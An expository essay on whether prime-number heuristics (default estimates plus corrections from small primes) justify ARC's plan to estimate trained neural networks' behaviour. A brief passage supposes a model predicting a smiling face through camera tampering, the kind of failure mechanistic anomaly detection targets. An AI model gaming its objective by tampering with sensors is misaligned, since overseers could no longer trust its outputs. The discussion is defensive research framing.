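# Are prime-number heuristics a fair analogy for explaining trained neural networks?

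## What the comparison between primes and networks claims

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Some of the simplest questions about primes have no proved answer, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs like 11 and 13 that differ by two. Number theorists still hold firm opinions on many of these questions and can often give numerical estimates. They make these estimates by treating facts about the primes as if they were random, multiplying probabilities, and then adjusting for known regularities. This is ordinary mathematical practice. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that an efficient search for a proof depends on judging how probable various unproved statements are.

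The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works to align future machine learning systems with human interests, hopes to calculate what a neural network will do from its internal structure. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers tuned by an automatic procedure, and nobody can yet explain in detail why large networks behave as they do. ARC's researchers point to the primes as a case where such calculation succeeds without proof. The strength of that precedent depends on why the method works for primes and how closely a trained network resembles them.

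### A default and its correction

The prime number theorem implies that a number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N equal to one million, that is about one chance in 14. If someone wants to estimate how many pairs (x, x+1) below N consist of two primes, but doesn't know how the primality of x affects that of x+1, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities. This gives each pair a probability of 1/ln²N, for a total of about N/ln²N pairs, or roughly 5,200 below a million.

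*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is named after the rule behind this guess. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know nothing about how the two are related, we estimate the probability of both as P(A)P(B), and we revise if we later find a connection. For quantities, the rule is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the average or expected value. The paper does not present the rule as new. Terence Tao had stated it in almost the same form in a 2012 blog post, along with a companion rule for events that are obviously connected, in which we account for whatever causes the connection and then treat the events as independent.

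The 5,200 is a default estimate, meaning one made before anyone has pointed out any structure. It is badly wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. This report will call an elementary observation like that a correction. Here, a single correction reduces the estimate from 5,200 to one.

For twin primes, pairs (x, x+2), the default estimate is the same N/ln²N as in this case, reached by the same multiplication, but all the known corrections together raise it by only about 30%. The default alone is therefore no guide to how large the correction from structure will be.

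Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty, one of which they call chance. Each x between 10,000 and 10,100 has about a one in a hundred chance of starting a twin prime pair, so we expect about one pair in that interval, and finding none or two should not surprise us much. If we also treat the hundred candidates as independent, the number of pairs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives about a 37% chance of finding none.

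The other kind is defeasibility, the possibility that a later argument overturns the estimate altogether. The expected number of prime pairs (x, x+1) grows without limit as N grows, so if we also presume independence across different values of x, the calculation gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many of them. In fact (2, 3) is the only one, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The arithmetic is correct, but a probability computed this way measures chance and not defeasibility, and an error bar around the 5,200 would not have accounted for even numbers.

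### Estimators that take arguments

When number theorists make corrections, they use judgment to decide which considerations matter and how to combine them. ARC wants an algorithm that does this. It defines a heuristic argument as a chain of reasoning that yields a best guess and that a further argument can overturn. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally specified quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a number.

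The closest familiar analogue to a heuristic estimator is a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a statement. Neither searches for arguments of its own. But a verifier gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always returns an estimate, even when it has no arguments (this is the default estimate). An estimator must also accept several arguments at once, because they may shift the estimate in different directions.

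ARC's *Research update* on heuristic estimators gives a toy example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any square roots are computed, each of the twenty digits is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the default estimate for the sum is 90. Computing that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and computing that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. Each computation serves as an argument, and after all twenty the estimate is exact. Real arguments would be far more complicated and would apply to many terms at once, as the remark about even numbers does.

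Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant. Its estimate of aX + bY should be a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y. For any proof that X is at least zero, there should be a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. An argument irrelevant to X should not change the estimate of X. Repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate either. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY should be the product of their estimates.

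The last of these properties and the one about irrelevant arguments are informal, since nobody has precisely defined "a reason to think" or "irrelevant". The list still excludes some estimators that look harmless, such as one that finds the best provable upper and lower bounds on a quantity and returns their midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as ½, and these estimates add up to 2. In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not think having all six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

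The list deliberately omits one appealing property, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 with no known bias, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. This is bad luck when the arguments are chosen honestly, but someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually make it happen.

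### A network's average output as a mathematical quantity

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by multipliers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The weights start out random. During training, the network is run on many examples, its errors are scored with a formula called the loss, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network computes a fixed function f. For any chosen distribution of inputs, such as random numbers from a Gaussian bell curve, the average of f is a definite number. The count of primes below N has the same form, since it is N times the average of a function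 that returns 1 on primes and 0 on everything else. Neither number is random, since both follow from definitions, but they take too much calculation to work out.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a default estimate and its correction outside number theory. Their circuit has three input bits and two AND gates, which feed a final gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. If we assume independence at every gate, each AND gate is on with probability 3/8, and the final output is 1 with probability 30/64, a little under one half. The true probability is 1/4. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to switch on together. The default assumption of independence leaves this out for much the same reason that it leaves out even numbers when applied to primes.

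ARC has practical reasons for wanting an alternative to running a circuit or network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is impractical for very rare events. It takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², and the failures that worry people in AI safety may be rare, or may occur only on kinds of input that no tester can draw in advance. Sampling also doesn't show why a model's outputs are correct, even when a thousand correct outputs in a row are strong evidence that the next will be correct. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model which predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. The model might reach this prediction by predicting that a smiling person will be in the room, or by predicting that someone will tamper with the camera. ARC aims to tell such cases apart through what it calls mechanistic anomaly detection.

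The three authors place heuristic arguments between two other ways to look inside a network, formal verification and interpretability research. Formal verification gives certainty, but they doubt that anyone can expect proofs of even simple properties of very small models. Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a network is doing, but some networks may not work in a way that people can understand. A heuristic argument would lack the certainty of a proof, but a machine could check it whether or not a person could follow it.

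Paul Christiano's 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* gives the example of GPT-5.6, a large language model that solves a high share of mathematics problems generated from a simple distribution. Anyone can observe that share by testing the model, but nobody can derive it by analysing how the model works.

### The argument and its two readings

Spelled out, the step from primes to networks is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

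1. For the primes, a default estimate plus corrections for the dependencies that people notice gives good answers.
2. It does so because the primes have certain features.
3. Trained networks share those features, or the method can manage without them.
4. So default plus corrections can work for trained networks.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC use number theory more than any other field to support the first premise, because success is easiest to assess there. They went through the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated from a random sample that they could find a convincing argument based on the presumption of independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% follow from the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each integer x with probability 1/ln x. They rightly ask readers not to take these percentages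 too seriously, since they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing and knew in each case which answer mathematicians favour. It is also easier to argue for a conjecture that people already believe than to predict a number nobody has checked. Still, the premise is probably the safest of the three. For example, the corrected estimate for twin primes appears to agree with the counts.

The second and third premises are the ones most likely to fail. It is easier to agree that the method works for primes than to say which features of the primes make it work, and without knowing that, nobody can check whether networks have those features. ARC also gives examples from outside number theory, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to numbers. In one, fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table. If we treat the balls as independent, each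 has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either half after twenty seconds. In another, the cryptographic function SHA-256 turns an input into 256 output bits, and assuming independence gives a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that some 256-bit input yields all zeros. But in both examples, little structure remains that could make the independence assumption fail. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that its outputs would look random, whereas gradient descent builds structure into a network because structure lowers the loss.

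The third premise contains an "or", so the comparison has two readings. On the strong reading, networks are like primes in needing few corrections, and a modest list of easily stated structural facts would bring the default close to the truth. On the weak reading, networks are like primes only in that any large departure from the default has a describable reason, though for networks the description may be enormous and unlike anything in number theory.

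ARC's texts support the weak reading. The 2022 paper tentatively proposes that "everything happens for a reason", meaning roughly that no true mathematical statement remains wildly improbable once all the relevant heuristic arguments are considered. One ARC researcher, writing for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists a finite supply of twin primes as a surprise alongside a network that lies many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks. He writes that any such surprise must have a structural reason, an idea ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. He adds that heuristic arguments can fail, and claims only that a more sophisticated argument would then account for the failure.

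ARC's *Competing with sampling* nearly rejects the strong reading's claim about the number of corrections. It says that the explanation of a network, meaning the information about its structure given to the estimator, could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human. ARC does not require anyone to understand the explanation, so this is less of a concession than it sounds. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining a trained model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, one deduced from the model's structure without assuming that unseen inputs behave like sampled ones.

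The sentence that sounds most like the strong reading is in *Returning to ARC*, where Christiano writes that if we could explain how GPT-5.6 works, our predictions would agree with experiment as well as estimates in physics or number theory do. But he is describing how accurate the final estimate would be, and he doesn't say how many corrections it would take to get there. In the same passage he calls learning systems "quantitatively more complex" than other computations, which suggests it would take a great many.

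The weak reading is easier to defend but not very useful on its own. Under it, a table of a network's output on every possible input would count as a describable reason for the network's average output, even though the table would be useless. Christiano and colleagues similarly accept proofs by exhaustive checking as explanations but consider them bad ones. ARC therefore needs a claim between the two readings, that explanations may be huge but finding one is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano treats this as separate from the claim that explanations exist and puts its chances at "less than 50-50". His reason for optimism is that, in the history of mathematics, people found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and then reliably explained them by hand. The primes are part of that record, and they are evidence about networks to the extent that the regularities gradient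 descent finds are like the ones mathematicians found.

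## Why corrections from small primes repair estimates about primes

The estimate of 5,200 prime pairs (x, x+1) failed because of a fact about remainders on division by 2. Similar facts hold for division by 3, 5, 7 and every later prime, usually with milder effects, and a single formula covers them all. That formula is the main reason default estimates about primes are easy to repair.

### A random stand-in for the primes

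The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed the Cramér model in 1936. Its random set includes each whole number n from 3 upwards independently, with probability 1/ln n. If a statement holds for such a set with probability 1, we guess that it holds for the primes too. The model therefore gives a default estimate for almost any question about where primes lie.

Some of these defaults are very good. With probability 1, the number of members up to x differs from the area under the curve 1/ln t by little more than √x. The same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven (Banks, Ford and Tao, *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, 2019).

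The model also gives an estimate of the largest gap. The chance that y consecutive numbers near x are all missing from the set is about e^(−y/ln x), and such a run could start in about x places. The expected number of such runs is therefore about x·e^(−y/ln x), which falls below 1 once y exceeds ln²x. Cramér conjectured that the largest gaps between primes also grow like ln²x.

Other default estimates are plainly wrong. Half of the random set is even, and the set contains infinitely many pairs of neighbours. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, traces both errors to the model ignoring whether a small prime divides n when it assigns n a probability. For twin primes, the model gives the same N/ln²N as before. Number theorists generally believe this estimate is also wrong, but nobody can disprove it.

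### The twin prime correction, one prime at a time

A random number has probability 2/3 of not being a multiple of 3. If x and x+2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9. But 3 divides x if x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, and 3 divides x+2 if x leaves remainder 1. Neither is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, so the true probability is 1/3, and we should multiply the default estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4.

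The correction for the prime 2 raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Since x and x+2 are either both even or both odd, both are odd half of the time, not a quarter of the time as they would be if they were independent, which gives a factor of 2. For any odd prime p, two of the p possible remainders of x make either x or x+2 divisible by p, so the factor is (1−2/p)/(1−1/p)², which simplifies to 1 − 1/(p−1)².

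| Prime | True chance that it divides neither x nor x+2 | Chance under independence | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.354 |

The product keeps falling, but more and more slowly, towards a limit of about 1.3203. After four primes it is 3.5% above the limit, and after the 25 primes below 100 it is about 0.2% above.

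For a fixed set of primes, multiplying the factors for different primes is exact and needs no further assumption of independence. In any six consecutive numbers, each combination of a remainder on division by 2 and a remainder on division by 3 occurs exactly once, and the same holds for any set of primes over a run whose length is their product. But these products grow very fast. The primes below 50 have a product of about 6 × 10¹⁷, so once the set includes larger primes, we never see a full run.

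Hardy and Littlewood, who published the twin prime formula in the 1920s, knew about this problem. A number x is prime exactly when no prime up to √x divides it, so we might estimate the density of primes near x by multiplying 1 − 1/p over all those p. This gives about 1.12/ln x, which is 12% above the true density. Extending the product to all primes below x should make no difference, but it halves the estimate. Banks and colleagues quote what Hardy and Littlewood wrote about such arguments: "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

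The twin prime calculation avoids this problem by taking the overall density, 1/ln x, from the prime number theorem. It uses remainders only to calculate the ratio of the chance for a pair to the square of the chance for a single number.

The figure of 5,200 treats every number below a million as if it were close to a million, although smaller numbers are more often prime. Adding up 1/ln²t over all t below a million instead gives about 6,250, and multiplying by 1.3203 gives 8,248. There are 8,169 twin prime pairs below a million, so the corrected estimate is off by 1%. Below a billion, the estimate is 3,425,308 and the count is 3,424,506, a difference of about 0.02%. Banks and colleagues cite extensive calculations for twin primes and two patterns of three primes that support an error of roughly √N.

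This agreement does not prove that the list of corrections is complete. It is somewhat reassuring that Hardy and Littlewood reached the same formula on a completely different basis, as Pintz notes, using a technique called the circle method.

### What makes the repair easy

The recipe works for any pattern of k numbers. For each prime p, we count the different remainders that the pattern's offsets leave on division by p, call that number ν, and multiply the default estimate by (1−ν/p)/(1−1/p)^k. For (x, x+1), the offsets 0 and 1 cover both remainders on division by 2, so the factor is zero and so is the whole estimate. The triple (x, x+2, x+4) has a nonzero factor at 2, but its offsets cover all three remainders on division by 3, and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. A constraint that comes from remainders on division by one prime is called a local obstruction. The formula that raises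 the twin prime estimate by a third also gives zero for the patterns that cannot occur more than a handful of times.

We know the possible obstructions in advance. There is one for each prime, and each has an exact formula. Their effects multiply, so we don't have to work out how the obstruction at 3 interacts with the one at 5. For twin primes, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the first few give most of the answer. The list of obstructions is infinite, but a program of a few lines can produce any entry.

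The estimate converges quickly only when the pattern is short. Banks and colleagues show that, for a pattern of k numbers, stopping at primes up to z leaves a relative error of order k²/z, provided z is larger than the offsets. A pair therefore needs few primes, but a pattern of 100 numbers may need primes well past 10,000. Once a pattern has more than roughly ln x/ln ln x members, its expected number of occurrences up to x can fall below one, leaving no reliable estimate to correct.

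### Primes in short intervals

Everyone who used the Cramér model knew it needed these corrections for questions like twin primes. According to Pintz, mathematicians generally believed before 1985 that it needed none for counts of primes over longer stretches, where the effects of small primes seemed to average out.

For a fixed number λ above 2, the interval from x to x + (ln x)^λ should contain about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes. Near x = 10¹⁸, for example, λ = 3 gives an interval about 71,000 long, with about 1,700 expected primes. Under the Cramér model, the ratio of the actual count to the expected count tends to 1 as x grows, with no exceptions. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the primes. For each λ, there are intervals arbitrarily far out with too many primes by at least some fixed percentage, and others with too few.

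The cause is the pattern left by crossing out the multiples of small primes. If we cross out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, the pattern of surviving numbers repeats every 210 numbers, and 48 of each 210 survive, or about 2.3 in every ten. But of the ten numbers right after a multiple of 210, only the first survives. The numbers from 2 to 10 all have a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, and adding a multiple of 210 does not change that.

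The same thing happens if we cross out the multiples of all primes up to some bound z. Right after any multiple of the product of these primes, the survivors form the same pattern as right after zero. In 1937, A. A. Buchstab worked out how many survivors lie between 0 and a fixed power of z. Their count is the average number times a factor that depends on the power, and this factor keeps crossing 1 however large the power gets.

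Maier still had to connect survivors to primes. Under suitable conditions, each surviving remainder contains the same share of primes, so the number of primes in an interval, averaged over many multiples of the product, is proportional to the number of survivors. When the intervals have too many survivors, some of them must therefore contain too many primes. The product of the primes up to z is about e^z, so many multiples fit below x only if z is below ln x. This is why the irregularities appear in intervals whose length is a power of ln x. Varying z produces both excesses and shortages of primes in intervals of the same length.

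The survey *The distribution of prime numbers* describes the argument as a kind of uncertainty principle, because the primes cannot be evenly spread both in short intervals and among remainders. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) finds a similar failure in the ways of writing a number as a sum of three primes.

These intervals are rare. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a theorem of Atle Selberg shows that the default count is right for almost every starting point once the interval is much longer than ln²x. A test on randomly chosen intervals would probably not have revealed the error.

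Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's random model by excluding multiples of small primes and raising the probability of selecting each remaining number to compensate. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves eight numbers in every 30, so the probability for each rises from Cramér's 1/ln n to 3.75/ln n. The full model uses more primes as n grows; *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025) uses all primes up to ln n/ln ln ln n. Banks and colleagues report that Granville's random set has the right number of twin primes and also shows Maier's irregularities.

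Pintz points out that mathematicians could have written down this corrected model right after Cramér's, and that with Buchstab's 1937 result they could have expected Maier's irregularities decades before he found them.

Researchers now routinely use the corrected model. Granville and Lumley (2020), in *Primes in short intervals*, recommend removing multiples of small primes before applying any version of Cramér's random model. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses their model to predict how far the number of primes in a short interval can differ from the default estimate. Researchers are also still applying random models to new questions. *Gilbreath's conjecture* (2026) applies one to a puzzle about repeatedly taking differences, starting with neighbouring primes.

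In some settings, the resemblance between the model and the primes has been proved. *The Exceptional Set in Goldbach's Problem with two Chen Primes* (2025) proves that the primes and a version of the Cramér model are both close to the same third function, in the sense that no wave-like pattern separates them by much. The proof has to allow for "exceptional zeros", which most number theorists think do not exist.

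### The largest gap

Crossing out multiples of small primes also changes the estimate for the largest gap. Take an interval of length y, where y is about ln²x. Crossing out the multiples of primes up to √y leaves about 1.123·y/ln y survivors on average. But right after a multiple of the product of those primes, the survivors correspond to the primes between √y and y, which number only about y/ln y. With fewer places for a prime to appear, a run without primes can be longer. The largest gap in Granville's model is therefore at least about 1.1229·ln²x, compared with ln²x in Cramér's. The constant is 2e^(−γ), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it is also the source of the 12% error that troubled Hardy and Littlewood. Ford, Heath-Brown and Konyagin state Granville's conjecture for the primes as a lower bound, which says that the largest gaps reach at least about this size infinitely often.

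The known gaps do not support Granville's revision over the original, so for now the case for his constant rests entirely on the argument behind it. Up to 10¹⁸, the largest ratio of a gap to ln²x is 0.9206, from a gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. At that size ln²x is about 1,230 and Granville's figure is about 1,381, which is further from the actual gap. Both formulas are claims about the limit. Banks and colleagues report that a third formula, ln x·(ln x − ln ln x), fits the data well. For this gap it gives about 1,105.

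Even with the full list of obstructions, the calculation can be hard. Banks and colleagues built a random set by choosing a random remainder for each prime up to about x^0.56 and removing every integer with that remainder. They show that the set's largest gap is at least about 1.1229·ln²x, but their upper bound is larger by a factor that grows slowly without limit. Making the bounds match would require finding the smallest number of integers that any choice of remainders can leave in an interval, which nobody knows how to do.

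### Last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run the four endings are equally common. If one prime's ending gave no information about the next prime's, the 16 possible pairs of endings would also be equally common, and each would occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) counted the pairs among those primes in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*.

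| First prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

Consecutive primes share a last digit about 18% of the time, when we would expect 25%. This gap is far larger than any difference in how often each last digit occurs.

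Consecutive primes share a last digit less often than expected partly because, after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, and any of them may be prime. We can measure this effect with a random set that leaves out multiples of 2 and 5 but is otherwise like Cramér's. At the density of the first 100 million primes, consecutive members of such a set share a last digit about 20% of the time. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan show that this effect cannot explain the whole bias, because it shrinks faster than the bias they predict as the primes get larger.

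The prime 3 accounts for much of the rest. A step of 6, 12 or 18 from a prime above 3 never lands on a multiple of 3, whereas a step of 10 or 20 does half the time. The next prime has the same last digit only if the gap is 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 30 is the first of these that always avoids multiples of 3. The average gap in this range is about 20, so another prime usually comes before that. A revised version of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) similarly explains that 7 is the most common last digit after 1 because the most common gap is 6.

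If we also leave multiples of 3 out of the random set, repeats fall to about 18.6%, compared with 18.1% in the table. The chance that a number ending in 9 is followed by one ending in 1 is about 32% in both. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 is therefore enough to reproduce nearly all of the effect.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan did the calculation with the whole list. For x+h to be the next prime after x, both numbers must be prime and everything between them must be composite. They expanded this condition into a sum over patterns of primes, each with its own Hardy–Littlewood estimate, and argued that only the corrections for pairs matter much. In the resulting formula, the bias shrinks toward zero, but only about as fast as ln ln x/ln x.

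The slow decay comes from the delay we saw with 3. The chance of avoiding multiples of 3 averages two thirds over steps of 10, 20 and 30, as it would under independence, but the step that brings the average up to two thirds comes last. The corresponding step is 70 for 7 and 110 for 11, and the shortfalls from all these primes add up.

The formula also fits well for other divisors. Among primes up to 10¹², equal shares would give 9.40 billion cases in which two consecutive primes both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The formula gives 8.63 billion, and the actual count is 8.60 billion.

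Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan may already have known about the bias when they derived the formula, but the formula has no constants they could have adjusted to fit it. Their reasoning also has other consequences that they could check. For example, four particular patterns of remainders on division by 8 should be almost equally common, and their counts up to 10¹¹ all lie between 278.67 and 278.70 million. However, the derivation depends on a strong, unproved form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

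The same pair corrections also affect longer intervals. *Primes in short intervals*, by Montgomery and Soundararajan, studies intervals of length H at points up to N, counting each prime p with weight ln p. The Cramér model gives this weighted count a variance of H·ln N, but the paper's evidence points to H·ln(N/H). For intervals of length one million among numbers up to 10¹², this would make the variance half of what the Cramér model's independent coin tosses give.

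Maier's theorem and the last-digit bias both surprised people who already knew that small primes matter. To repair each estimate, someone had to notice that known obstructions, not a new kind, affected a question where they had seemed to cancel out, and then do a harder calculation. I don't consider this a small step, since it took almost fifty years in Maier's case.

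## Where number theory has structure that remainders do not show

Maier's theorem and the last-digit bias surprised number theorists, but small primes explain both. We could list obstructions of this kind in advance and check them one prime at a time, but some default estimates in number theory fail for other reasons. One of the clearest examples involves an equation about cubes, which Christiano and colleagues work through in an appendix.

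### Fermat's equation for cubes

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem took more than 350 years to prove. For a default estimate, let n = 3 and let a be the larger of a and b. Then b can be any whole number from 1 to a, and each sum a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³. About 0.26a of the a³ numbers in that range are cubes. If we assume the sums are as likely to be cubes as other numbers in the range, each of the a sums has a chance of about 0.26/a² of being a cube, so we expect about 0.26/a solutions for each a.

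Added up over all a up to N, this is roughly 0.26·ln N, which grows without limit. If we also treat different values of a as independent, there is a solution with probability 1. For fourth powers, the expected number for each a is about 0.19/a², so the total is finite, and the probability of any solution is 2.8%. That probability is 0.14% for fifth powers and 0.005% for all higher powers together. So the default correctly makes solutions unlikely for every exponent above 3, but for cubes it gives probability 1 to a solution when none exists.

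For cubes, the default predicts only about one solution with *a* up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. Under the default, the chance of that was about 5%, so the result is suspicious but not decisive.

The usual corrections don't help much. Christiano and colleagues work through them for fourth powers, starting from an estimate of 2.8%. Checking a = 6 by hand and finding no solution lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so only values with no common factor count as new chances, which lowers it to 1.4%. Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

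For cubes, any finite number of corrections like the last three would only multiply the expected number of solutions by a constant, so it would still grow without limit. Allowing for common factors, for example, reduces the expected number of solutions up to a million from three to just under two, but the probability that a solution exists stays at 1. Remainders cannot rule out a solution either, because 1³ + 0³ = 1³, so numbers with remainders 1, 0 and 1 satisfy the equation in remainders for every divisor.

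The default fails because of an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

One solution would therefore give a second, much larger one, which would give a third, and so on. This breaks the assumption that solutions of different sizes are independent. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution must come from smaller ones in this way. The empty search for small solutions therefore rules out all solutions, and the probability that one exists drops from 1 to 0. Finding the identity is much easier than proving Fermat's last theorem, but we wouldn't find it by going through a list of primes.

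### Two equations with the same default

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers either. The default disagrees. It gives roughly 0.1·ln N solutions with a, b and c up to N, which again grows without limit, and puts the expected number at about one for N near 400,000. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest solution:

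95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to argue that the failure for cubes is unusual, and that a default that predicts very few solutions is typically right. But the default predicts that the number of solutions grows slowly and without limit for both equations, and nothing in the calculation indicates that it is right about one and wrong about the other.

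The difference comes from the geometry of cubic equations. Dividing a³ + b³ = c³ by c³ gives the curve X³ + Y³ = 1, and solutions correspond to its rational points, which are points whose coordinates are fractions. This is an elliptic curve, which here means a smooth cubic curve with at least one rational point. A line through two rational points on such a curve meets it at a third rational point, and the tangent line at one rational point also meets the curve at another. Mathematicians use this to define a kind of addition that makes the rational points a group. The identity given above comes from repeatedly adding a point to itself.

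An example is X³ + Y³ = 9, which does have solutions. Starting from 2³ + 1³ = 9, the same identity gives 919³ − 271³ = 9 × 438³, and we can continue forever.

The number of rational points on a cubic curve with numerators and denominators up to M grows like (ln M)^(r/2), where the rank r is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Naive counting suggests growth like ln M for every cubic curve, which matches the actual rate when the rank is 2. Curves of rank 3 or more have far more points than this estimate, and curves of rank 0, like Fermat's, have only finitely many.

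Remainders still give some information here. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which is still open, says roughly that we can recover an elliptic curve's rank by counting the solutions to its equation modulo p for every prime p and looking at how the counts accumulate. But no finite list of primes is enough, whereas for twin primes the first few give nearly the whole correction.

### A polynomial with no prime values

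Fermat's equation is arguably not about primes, but polynomials provide a closer case. Number theorists write F₂[u] for the system of polynomials in u whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. This system behaves much like the whole numbers. Irreducible polynomials, which do not factor into polynomials of lower degree, play the role of primes. About 1 in n polynomials of degree n is irreducible, much as about 1 in ln x whole numbers near x is prime.

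Bateman and Horn extended the Hardy–Littlewood recipe to prime values of polynomials such as n² + 1, and there is a natural version for F₂[u]. Bary-Soroker and Jarden (2012), in *On the Bateman-Horn Conjecture about Polynomial Rings*, cite a 1962 theorem of Swan that contradicts that version. The theorem implies that g⁸ + u³ is reducible for every polynomial g in F₂[u].

No irreducible polynomial divides every value of g⁸ + u³, so there is no local obstruction. Setting g = 0 gives u³, whose only irreducible factor is u, and setting g = 1 gives 1 + u³, which u does not divide. Local corrections also leave the estimate unchanged. Modulo any irreducible polynomial, taking eighth powers only rearranges the remainders, so exactly one remainder of g makes g⁸ + u³ divisible by that polynomial. A random polynomial has the same chance of being divisible, so every correction factor is exactly 1.

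If g has degree d, then g⁸ + u³ has degree 8d, so its chance of being irreducible is 1/(8d) under the default. There are 2²⁰ polynomials g of degree 20, so we would expect about 6,550 irreducible values, but there are none.

The reason is that the values have an even number of irreducible factors, and an irreducible polynomial has exactly one. For example, g = u + 1 gives u⁸ + u³ + 1, which is (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1). (If u divides g, then u³ divides the value, so we can set that case aside.)

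The number of irreducible factors is even because of a classical theorem about polynomials over F₂ without repeated factors. The theorem uses the discriminant, a quantity calculated from a polynomial and its derivative. We treat the coefficients as ordinary whole numbers, compute the discriminant, and divide by 8. If the remainder is 1, the number of irreducible factors is even exactly when the degree is even. The derivative of g⁸ + u³ is 8g⁷g′ + 3u², and the first term doesn't affect the remainder because it is a multiple of 8. The rest of the calculation depends on g only through its constant term, and the remainder is always 1. The degree is eight times the degree of g, so the number of factors is even. The exception is g = 1, where the degree is 3, but the polynomial still has two factors, 1 + u and 1 + u + u².

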